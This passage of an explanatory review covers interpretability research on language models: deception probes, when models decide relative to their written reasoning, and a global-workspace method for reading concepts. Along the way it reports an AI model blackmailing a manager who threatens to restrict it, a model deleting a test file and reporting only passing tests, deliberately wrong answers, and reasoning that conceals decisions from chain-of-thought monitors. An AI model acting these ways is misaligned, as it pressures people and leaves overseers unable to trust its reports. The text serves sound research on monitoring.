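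Role-play is harder to rule out. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who would write prompts like these, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would score the reply as dishonest, but Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone, just as an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to the audience.

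A wrong answer can also be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. Researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it that the correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and asked for a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted to deceive the user would not have revealed that. Smith and colleagues think the model may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and answering in the required format.

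The third possibility is that the prompt has changed what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues infer that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, so its answer was false but not a lie. The contrast with pretending supports this, although a model trying to keep up a lie would also be hard to talk out of it.

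A lie detector may miss a model whose beliefs have changed, because the model may not be lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behave with equal hostility, one that conceals it and one that rationalises it. One probe flagged the first model in 96 per cent of cases and the second in 21 per cent, below the 33 per cent for an honest model. The second model may indeed not be lying, but anyone relying on the probe would get no warning of its hostility.

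We can often work out what animals believe from what they do, because we have a good idea of what they want. With language models, we are usually unsure of both the beliefs and the wants. Smith and colleagues consider five ways around this problem and think each is useful but insufficient.

| Workaround | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Researchers still have to establish what it believes, and whether a line spoken in a role counts as a falsehood |
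| Use the chain of thought to label deception | This misses deception that the model doesn't write down, and a detector may learn to recognise only the written kind |
| Train a model to lie, or to hold a chosen false belief | Training may produce only a reflex, and it is as hard to confirm an implanted belief as any other |
| Study deception in ordinary use | The model's actions provide better evidence than talk, but each case has more possible explanations |
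| Train on simple deception and hope the detector generalises | It might, but nobody can check without confirmed cases of strategic deception |

### Changing whose state it is

A researcher can reduce false alarms by adding a test that separates the model's own states from those it depicts. In the earlier example, the feature fired in 90 cases where the model decided and 270 where it only read. Suppose this test passes 90 per cent of the deciding cases and 5 per cent of the reading cases. That leaves 81 real cases and about 14 false alarms, so the chance that the model is deciding rises from 25 to 86 per cent.

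The most direct test attributes the same text to different sources. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in a message from the assistant, the user or the system prompt. In 13 of 25 models, the activations distinguished the assistant's version from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify which messages were their own, and no model without this distinction in its activations could.

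The team then edited the mark in six models. When they replaced the values of a few directions in each layer with those for a user message, the models almost stopped claiming their own messages as theirs. The same edits could change what a model did in a guessing game. In the game, one message announced that its writer had picked a secret number, and the model was supposed to invite a guess if it had written that message or make a guess if the user had. In every version where the game worked, at least one edit moved the model towards the expected role.

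This helps to distinguish the assistant from the user, but probably not from characters the assistant invents. The mark depends on which message the text appears in, and if the assistant writes a story about a swindler, the swindler's lines are part of an assistant message.

Researchers can also test whether a probe transfers between roles. If a probe trained on the assistant's deceptions responds just as strongly to a character's, it is detecting deception in general. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training examples matter. In its game, a model learns to tell an ally the truth about a secret bit (0 or 1) and to tell a rival the opposite. A probe for the true bit, trained only on conversations with the ally, ranked the cases with the rival almost perfectly backwards (AUROC 0.006).

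With the ally, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either, and its result doesn't show that the model was hiding the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. But the prompt states the bit, so even this probe may be detecting a stored copy of it rather than a belief.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar confusions in probes from earlier research. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as a helpful assistant and some as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one an assistant prompt, so recognising the prompt was enough. When the researchers placed both kinds of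 answer after the character prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, well below chance.

In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Nearly all the older probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that separate truth from obedience, and it scored about 0.98 whichever prompt came first.

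However, they count any statement that contradicts the assistant's usual answer as a lie, even when the model is playing a flat-earther who believes it. Because their probe detects false statements across roles, it can't distinguish an actor from a liar. Such a probe may be enough for someone who only wants to catch misinformation. To detect the assistant's own deceptions, researchers would need training examples in which the assistant and its characters each deceive and each tell the truth.

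The remaining test is to see what the state controls. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, examines a direction for pain that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported as responding to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. Ferrara's measurements agree in some early and middle layers but not in late ones. Adding the direction did affect choices. Offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in at least 80 per cent of trials. With a direction for sadness, it did so in at most 29 per cent. (The models almost never reported the pain when asked.)

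That shows the direction can drive the model's choices, but a state can do this without being specifically the model's own. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used steering to attach pleasant or unpleasant associations to zones that the model could choose between. The model's choices followed those associations largely regardless of whether the steering had been applied during its own visit to the zone or someone else's.

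The emotion vectors behave in a similar way. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI assistant learns that the manager about to restrict it is having an affair. The "desperate" vector rises sharply when the model reads the manager's email begging a colleague to keep quiet, and again when the model considers blackmailing him. Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering away from it made it less common. The same vector responds to the manager's desperation and affects what the assistant does, so it may make little sense to ask whose desperation the vector represents, though we can still ask what the assistant does and why.

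Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file and reported only that the five tests passed. Researchers could have rerun the task with a user who could see every deletion. If the model mentioned the file to that user and left it out only when the user couldn't see deletions, the omission would look much more like deliberate concealment than a careless habit of writing short reports.

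## Finding when a choice is made and whether written reasoning makes it

If Claude Mythos Preview chose to leave the deleted file out of its report, it could have made that choice before reasoning, while reasoning, or while writing the report. The timing matters to anyone who monitors models by reading their chains of thought, because reasoning written after a choice may be a justification that omits whatever produced the choice.

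Suppose an assistant has a weather tool and a user asks whether to take an umbrella. The assistant can call the tool or answer straight away. A researcher who wants to know when it chose can take four steps:

1. Decode the choice at successive points. Train probes on activations from before, during and after the reasoning, or cut the reasoning off at each point and make the model answer.
2. Control for words about to be written. Just before the model writes "I'll check the forecast", its activations have to carry those words, whether or not it has settled anything.
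3. Intervene. Change the activations or the text at the point where the choice seems to exist, and see whether the action changes too.
4. Offer new reasons. Give the model a reason against its choice before and after it seems to have settled, and see whether the settled choice resists.

Researchers nearly always take the first step and often the third. The second is recent, and the fourth is rare.

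### Tool calls that a probe can predict before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of choice in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, in which some requests call for a tool and others don't, for instance because no available tool fits.

The team trained linear probes to predict whether a run would end in a tool call. They scored each probe by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Using activations from just before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

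The scores then dropped to a low point about 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The probes made the same prediction before the reasoning as at the end in over 80 per cent of runs, and their final predictions almost always matched what the model did.

This shows that something in the early activations predicts the choice, but that something might not be the choice itself. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, the request makes a tool call unlikely. A probe that detected this mismatch would predict the choice well even if the model hadn't yet made it. Similarly, the early brain activity in Libet's experiment may have been only a possible cause of a decision. A classifier trained only on the text would show how well the prompt alone predicts the choice, but the main results don't include one.

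The researchers then intervened. They averaged the activations from before the reasoning over runs with a tool call, subtracted the average over the other runs, and used the difference as a steering vector. They tested it on 100 new examples in each direction. At the strongest setting, it changed the model's action this often:

| Model and benchmark | Steering away from a tool call | Steering towards a tool call |
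|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

At the weakest setting, the rates ranged from 3 to 29 per cent. As a control, the team steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it changed no choices. So the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect.

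The vector clearly influences tool calls. But Esakkiraja and colleagues applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its reasoning, so it may have affected the choice at any point. Another of their results counts against the idea that the reasoning came too late to affect the choice. On When2Call, the strongest steering towards a tool call worked on Qwen3-4B 62 per cent of the time when the model reasoned first, but only 29 per cent when it didn't. If the reasoning only justified a choice the model had already made, it shouldn't have made the model so much easier to steer.

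The reasoning often justified the new choice. When a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, it reasoned that the volume tool must be what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the responses had changed, and they agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

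Qwen3-4B invented reasons much less often when steering stopped it from calling a tool. It mostly hedged and went over the question again at greater length. A model can evidently write plausible reasons for a choice that an experimenter has steered it into, and someone who read only the text wouldn't know about the steering. This is weaker evidence about ordinary runs, which involve no steering.

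### Interrupting the model

A researcher can also interrupt the reasoning after each sentence and make the model answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues did this with several models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during the reasoning for only 32 per cent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

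These averages combine very different tasks. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B after the team smoothed out changes that lasted only a few sentences.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Problems with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 1,193 |

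The result for choosing a tool is consistent with what the early probes showed in the tool-call study. On numeric problems, however, the answer changed more than three quarters of the time, so the paper's title hardly describes those results.

Even where the answer never changed, "decide early" may be too strong. A forced answer is what the model outputs when its reasoning is interrupted, and it may be a guess. Someone who has a hunch about a sum, then works it out and gets the same number, hadn't decided on the answer when they had the hunch. The later tokens may still have been useful, because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged but would have changed it if there had been a mistake. However, Datta and colleagues found that stopping early could save 500 tokens per query while reducing accuracy by about 2 per cent, so most of the checking made no difference in practice.

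*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of commitment for arithmetic: a model has committed to a correct answer only if it would keep giving that answer at every later interruption. Models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, but they did worse partway through their reasoning and became stable only near the end, so an answer available at the start was not yet settled.

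Training a probe can also build in a definition of commitment that is never stated. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids this by defining commitment before any probe is trained, using the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. The probe is then checked against a definition that does not depend on its training.

### A choice that forms late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a different choice. The model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and had to choose whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was right at about 13 per cent of the decision points.

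Before the model reasoned, a probe on its activations predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added very little. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. The researchers fine-tuned a version of the model to give its choice without reasoning. A probe on that version scored 0.997 at the prompt, which shows that the method can detect an early choice when there is one.

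They first had to rule out a misleading cue in their data. The moments that called for speech came from scenarios written for that purpose, while many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe trained on the mixture could score well by detecting the kind of text. The figures above therefore come from comparisons within one kind of scenario.

The low scores through three quarters of the reasoning are better evidence than the high score at the end, because by the end the model may already have written its conclusion, and the next thing it produces is the choice itself. The early result is also limited, because with complete conversations instead of three-line extracts, the activations before reasoning predicted the choice somewhat better than the text alone, though still much less well than those after it.

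The difference between the studies is probably due largely to their tasks. Whether a tool fits a request is often clear from the prompt, while deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes more thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares four tasks with the same five models and finds a similar split. Probes applied before the reasoning scored at least 0.988 when the task was to spot anachronisms, but between 0.688 and 0.878 when it was logical deduction. Logical deduction was also the task where the models did worst without reasoning and improved most with it.

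### A settled answer or the next word

A model that works through several candidate answers has to name them, including the ones it will reject. Just before it writes a name, its activations contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe for the model's answer could detect this information, and researchers could mistake it for a decision.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, built a control for this. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and asked it to write out its reasoning. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only solutions where it hadn't yet named the right one. They then trained the same kind of probe on two targets: the candidate the model was about to name and its final answer.

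The probe for the next name was right 96.6 per cent of the time, and the probe for the final answer 22.1 per cent. Guessing would get the final answer 18.6 per cent of the time. The next name is never the final answer in these cases, so a probe that had learned only to exclude the final answer would choose among one fewer candidate and be right 23.4 per cent of the time. Subtracting these baselines gives the gap:

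(.966 − .234) − (.221 − .186) = .732 − .035 ≈ .70

At that point, the probes could read the next word almost perfectly but could hardly read the final answer. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with a gap of .575 between the two. The answer probe's accuracy also rose sharply just before the model wrote its conclusion, from 18 per cent sixteen tokens before it named its answer to 86 per cent one token before.

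The probe might have been too weak to find the answer. To check, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7 per cent, so the probe could detect a weak signal of that kind. The model might still have represented its answer in another form that the probe couldn't read.

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with its reasoning mode on, using probes that could draw on all the text so far. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by .628, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its own by only .230. The final answer could be predicted even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model went on to answer wrongly, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and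 the correct one 11.5 per cent, so it was detecting the model's answer rather than computing the correct one.

The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and the positions tested, so it is unclear what reversed the result. The team tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by testing two models on both tasks. But on the puzzles, the probes for the next name failed to train properly under the new method, so the comparison produced no usable result. The team doesn't treat this failure as evidence that the information was missing.

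Their interventions were inconclusive too. They first checked whether steering could change an answer when applied at the point where the model gives it. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the rest of that experiment. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations before one name with those from before another. The next name changed to match in 70 per cent of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent when they replaced nothing. This fits the idea that the next word and the final answer are separate, although we should expect activations from just before a word to control that word.

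The control matters more for some of the earlier results than for others. Before a model starts reasoning, its next word is unlikely to be a tool call, so the upcoming word is a poor explanation for the early probes' results in the tool-call study. It explains much better the nearly perfect scores that both that study and Mendi and Bent found at the end.

### When the written reasoning does the work

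In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' chains of thought short or added mistakes to them to test whether the models' answers depended on the text. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model didn't need the missing part. They found that this dependence varied with the task and the size of the model, and later studies have mostly tried to explain why.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding a model's answer partway through its reasoning. The first was a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far, because simple linear probes did little better than chance. The second was to force the model to answer at that point. The third was a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning so far and reported whether the text had indicated an answer. The paper calls reasoning performative when the probe can identify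 the answer long before the monitor can find it in the text.

To measure this, they compared how fast the probe and the monitor gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. A difference near 0 means the text reveals the answer about as fast as it forms in the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was .417 on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests general knowledge, and .012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was .435 and .227, so some of that model's reasoning on the harder questions was also performative.

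In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave over 90 per cent to one option from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Training could explain this without the show for an audience that "performative" suggests. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for correct answers, so nothing in that reward discourages them from writing more than they need.

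Boppana and colleagues also found signs of real reconsideration. Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts were about half as common per step in runs where the probe's confidence stayed above 90 per cent throughout. But they didn't consistently come just before or just after a shift in the probe's confidence, so a "wait" in the text is poor evidence that the model is changing its answer at that moment.

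Difficulty also matters when researchers tamper with the written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes models that answer easy questions correctly despite errors inserted into their reasoning, but follow the written reasoning on hard questions even when it is wrong. How hard a question was for the particular model accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation that the statistical analysis explained, and the kind of error for 0.8 per cent. These results concern whether the text constrains the answer, which it can do without accurately recording the model's computation.

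The position of the error matters too. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence that most increases a model's confidence in its answer, and call it the commitment boundary. In gemma-4-26B-A4B-it it often came after only 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems:

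| Numbers changed | Answer kept when the changes come up to the boundary | Answer kept when the changes come after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence. That fits the top row better than the bottom one, where more than a quarter of the answers changed. The two conditions also aren't quite equivalent. The model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary when the errors came after it, but when the errors came up to the boundary, the team removed all the later text, including any checks that might have caught them.

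Cutting text also disrupts the model's usual format. In the conversation task, stopping the reasoning halfway changed 27.7 per cent of the choices, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. This model tends to speak up almost every time when its usual reasoning is missing, so the first figure alone does not show that the choices depended strongly on the content of the second half. The difference between the two figures suggests that the first half of the reasoning had a modest effect of its own.

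A model may also follow reasoning that it would do better without. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied models that drive cars and control robots. When they replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, its navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. Yet models trained to choose the action first and explain it afterwards did better than those that reasoned first. Their training also differed in other ways, so the order may not explain all of the improvement. Corrupting the text shows how far a model follows it, but doesn't show whether the model needs it.

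The maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues shows how strongly text can control a choice. They gave gpt-oss-20b the prompt from one situation followed by part of its reasoning from another. The model gave a probability of about 60 to 67 per cent to the move that reasoning had originally led to, and only 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made in the prompt's situation. Editing activations had much less effect. A steering vector for a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random vector. Replacing all the activations at one layer for the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected at most 20.8 per cent of the choices. One likely reason is that the model could still draw on the earlier text.

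Written reasoning may also help with one part of a choice more than another. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to find which of four buttons was most likely to show red. They could try buttons for several rounds before giving a final answer. For eight models, longer reasoning cut the losses from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the losses from poor choices of which button to try by only 3.0. In the one case where the team reports token counts, the models used more tokens on choosing which buttons to try, so the difference isn't due only to the amount of reasoning.

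### Whether the choice resists new reasons

None of this shows whether a settled choice would resist modest reasons against it, as Bratman's account of intention predicts. Testing that requires giving the system such reasons after it has chosen.

Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was the correct one. The model switched every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was 95 per cent or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6 per cent of the time.

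So resistance grew with confidence but remained weak. However, the sentence gave no reason for the other move, and it appeared in the middle of the model's own reasoning. People might also go along with a note in their own handwriting saying they had changed their mind. The researchers also sorted the cases by confidence, not by whether the model had passed its commitment point. A confident model should be harder to sway whether or not it has committed. Commitment in Bratman's sense would mean resisting a change more than the reasons for and against it can explain.

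An earlier experiment separates the two better. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice from a fictitious second model, and asked for a final answer. They sometimes showed Gemma its first answer and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden.

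The question and the advice were the same in both conditions, so the earlier choice itself influenced the final answer, as a settled intention should. But it did so only when the model could see a record of that choice. The effect may reflect models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have written, and it is not evidence of a commitment held outside that record. Kumaran and colleagues also found that opposing advice moved the models further than a correct calculation would justify, so models that were stubborn about an answer could also be talked out of it too easily.

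Under pressure, a model's answer can also change while its reasoning does not. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, pushed back repeatedly on correct answers. When a reasoning model gave in, its reasoning still supported the correct answer about half the time. If a choice is whatever controls what the model does, the model had changed its choice in those cases, but a monitor reading its reasoning would have found no sign of the change. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that reasoning models hold on to correct answers better than standard chat models. Neither paper compares pressure before a commitment point with pressure after it.

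The timing studies therefore test two marks of deciding: that an open question gets settled, and that the resulting state controls the action. They rarely test resistance, and they don't test whether a choice leads the system to work out means or rule out incompatible options. Some of the most striking results don't show even the first mark. When Qwen3-4B picks the same tool from start to finish, as it does in 98.8 per cent of cases, there is no evidence that the question was ever open. The model may be less like someone who decides early than like Al, who unlocks his office door every morning without having to decide.

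A fuller test of the assistant with the weather tool would use requests where its choice changes at least once during the reasoning. In some runs, the researcher would tell the model before the last change that the tool is slow. In others, the researcher would mention this only after the last change, at a point where the model is equally confident. If the model had settled on calling the tool by then, the later mention should change its choice less often than the earlier one. In a third set of runs, the researcher would tell the model after the last change that the tool is offline. If the model still tried to call it, its behavior would be closer to a routine than to a decision.

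## Telling thinking about something from merely processing it

A model that continues a Spanish passage has to use the fact that the passage is in Spanish, or it would drift into another language. Fluent speakers do the same without thinking about which language they are speaking. We can't tell from the model's chain of thought whether it is thinking about the language, because it may do so without writing anything about it.

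*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to tell silent thinking from automatic processing. The researchers work at Anthropic and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They set a higher standard for thinking than our minimum, which even a pocket calculator meets.

### Five properties

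Gurnee and colleagues take their criteria from research on conscious access, meaning the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Conscious access is defined by what the information can be used for, and they take no position on whether models feel anything.

A touch typist illustrates the distinction. Her fingers find every key, but she may struggle to say which letter is to the left of J. Once she has looked and seen that it is H, she can do several things that her finger habit doesn't allow. She can report the fact, recall it on request, and keep it in mind while she does something else. She can also reason from it, for instance to work out that "hust" is probably a slip for "just", and use it in tasks other than typing, such as drawing a keyboard.

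The fifth property is selectivity. Her typing doesn't depend on the fact she has just learned, so it continues as before. Selectivity matters because if every state inside a model had the other four properties, they wouldn't distinguish thinking from representation in general.

Global workspace theory explains why these properties go together in people. Bernard Baars proposed it, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed it into an account of the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar role in a language model.

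### The Jacobian lens

They began with report, and searched for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer and a token. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the final layer's vector at that token and at each later one. For tiny changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it.
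2. Average these matrices over all the tokens in about a thousand texts. This gives one matrix per layer.
3. To read an activation, multiply it by that layer's matrix, then apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

In symbols, with x(l, t) for the residual stream at layer l and token t:

J(l) = E[ ∂x(final, t′) / ∂x(l, t) ], for t′ ≥ t

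lens(x) = softmax( W · norm( J(l) · x ) )

E is the average over texts and tokens, W is the model's own matrix for turning a final vector into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The averaging matters because a single text mixes the model's general readiness to output a word with whatever the model is using the concept for at that moment. If the text contains a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening "spider" should make the model more likely to output "8", while in other texts it would favour other words. Averaging over many unrelated texts should remove these particular effects and leave the one they share, which is to make the model readier to output "spider".

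An older method, the logit lens, leaves out the Jacobian and reads a middle layer as if it were the last. It works well in late layers but often produces fragments in earlier ones. Another, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's eventual output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the final answer. On one question, which the model answered "red" after first identifying Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" almost from the start, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

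The readings can differ completely from what the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the reading changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" from earlier to later layers. In the last few layers it changed to "edly", the rest of the word.

About 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues approximate a workspace with the part of an activation that a few of these directions can reconstruct, which they call the activation's J-space component. Readings are meaningful from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output.

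### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses a concept that the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another and leave the rest of the activation alone:

x(new) = x + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the directions for the two concepts, c gives the amount of each in the activation, and σ swaps the amounts. An activation with 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby" would end up with 1 of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby".

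The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model said soccer. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside the model, it said rugby. That is not very surprising, since they built the lens from effects on output. A better test used concept vectors found without the lens, by averaging the model's activations as it was about to talk about each concept. Only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in these vectors lay in the J-space. Swapping that part put the new answer among the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest at the same strength.

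The evidence on reasoning matters more here, because the replaced word isn't the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the model gave the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

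Swapping intermediate concepts such as "spider" took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't change the answer just by containing some "8", because then both swaps should work at the same layers. The researchers also built probes for the intermediate concepts without the lens and split each into a J-space part and the rest, as before. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when they held the concept's J-space values fixed, so most of the effect of the rest seems to pass through the J-space too.

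They tested flexible reuse by swapping "France" for "China" in the same way in several questions. The model's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. It also tended to fail where the original concept had been only weakly present in the reading. So the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

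The evidence is weakest for control on request. When the model copied a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange", which never appeared without the instruction. But merely mentioning a concept in the prompt had nearly as much effect as telling the model to focus on it. Telling it not to think about the concept hardly suppressed it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The best evidence of control is that concepts appeared much less often when the model was told they were irrelevant than when the prompt only mentioned them.

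### What runs without it

Gurnee and colleagues used the Spanish passage to test selectivity. They never named the language, and gave the model several tasks that depended on it. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
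| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it did) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The model uses the language in every task, but it takes it from the place the swap changed in only some of them. By this standard, the model thinks about the language when it names an author and merely processes it when it writes the next sentence.

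The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, including those the swap didn't affect. A concept can therefore appear in the lens's output without playing any part in what the model is doing. Anyone monitoring a model with the lens would need a swap, or something like it, to tell whether the model is using the concepts that appear.

In other cases, information enters the workspace only when a task calls for it. A model that breaks lines at a regular width must keep track of how many characters each line has. While the model was breaking lines, no numbers appeared in the reading, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. It answered 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65.

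Gurnee and colleagues also removed the workspace's contents wholesale by deleting the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The model's accuracy on two-step questions dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance barely changed on multiple-choice tests, sentiment judgments and finding answers in a passage.

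They interpret this as a difference between flexible and automatic tasks. But in all the tasks where performance held up, the answer was either one of a few options or already in the text, while in most of the tasks where it dropped, the model had to produce the answer itself. The model also got worse at recalling trivia, which takes little reasoning. So part of the damage may be to its ability to find words. That can't explain everything, because the model still continued ordinary text fluently. It also solved mathematics problems much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, as we would expect if writing the steps replaced work that the workspace normally does.

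The workspace accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, warns that this doesn't mean it occupies a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information. The workspace also seems to hold few separate ideas at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six at a time, and only one or two at any single layer.

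### Whose viewpoint it holds

The workspace exists before a model learns to act as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished model with its base version, which had learned only to predict text. They gave both models a message from a user who said their pain had gone after they took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. At the same word in the message, the finished model's reading included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the base model's included "pain", "now" and "feels". When the dose was safe, the finished model's reading changed to "safe", but the base model's stayed the same. When users mentioned a bereavement in passing, words of sympathy also appeared earlier in the finished model than in the base model.

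The finished model therefore begins to represent the assistant's reaction while it is still reading, which the earlier emotion vectors couldn't show. But "dangerous" is also a correct description of the dose, so training may have changed which facts the model works out early, not only whose reactions it represents.

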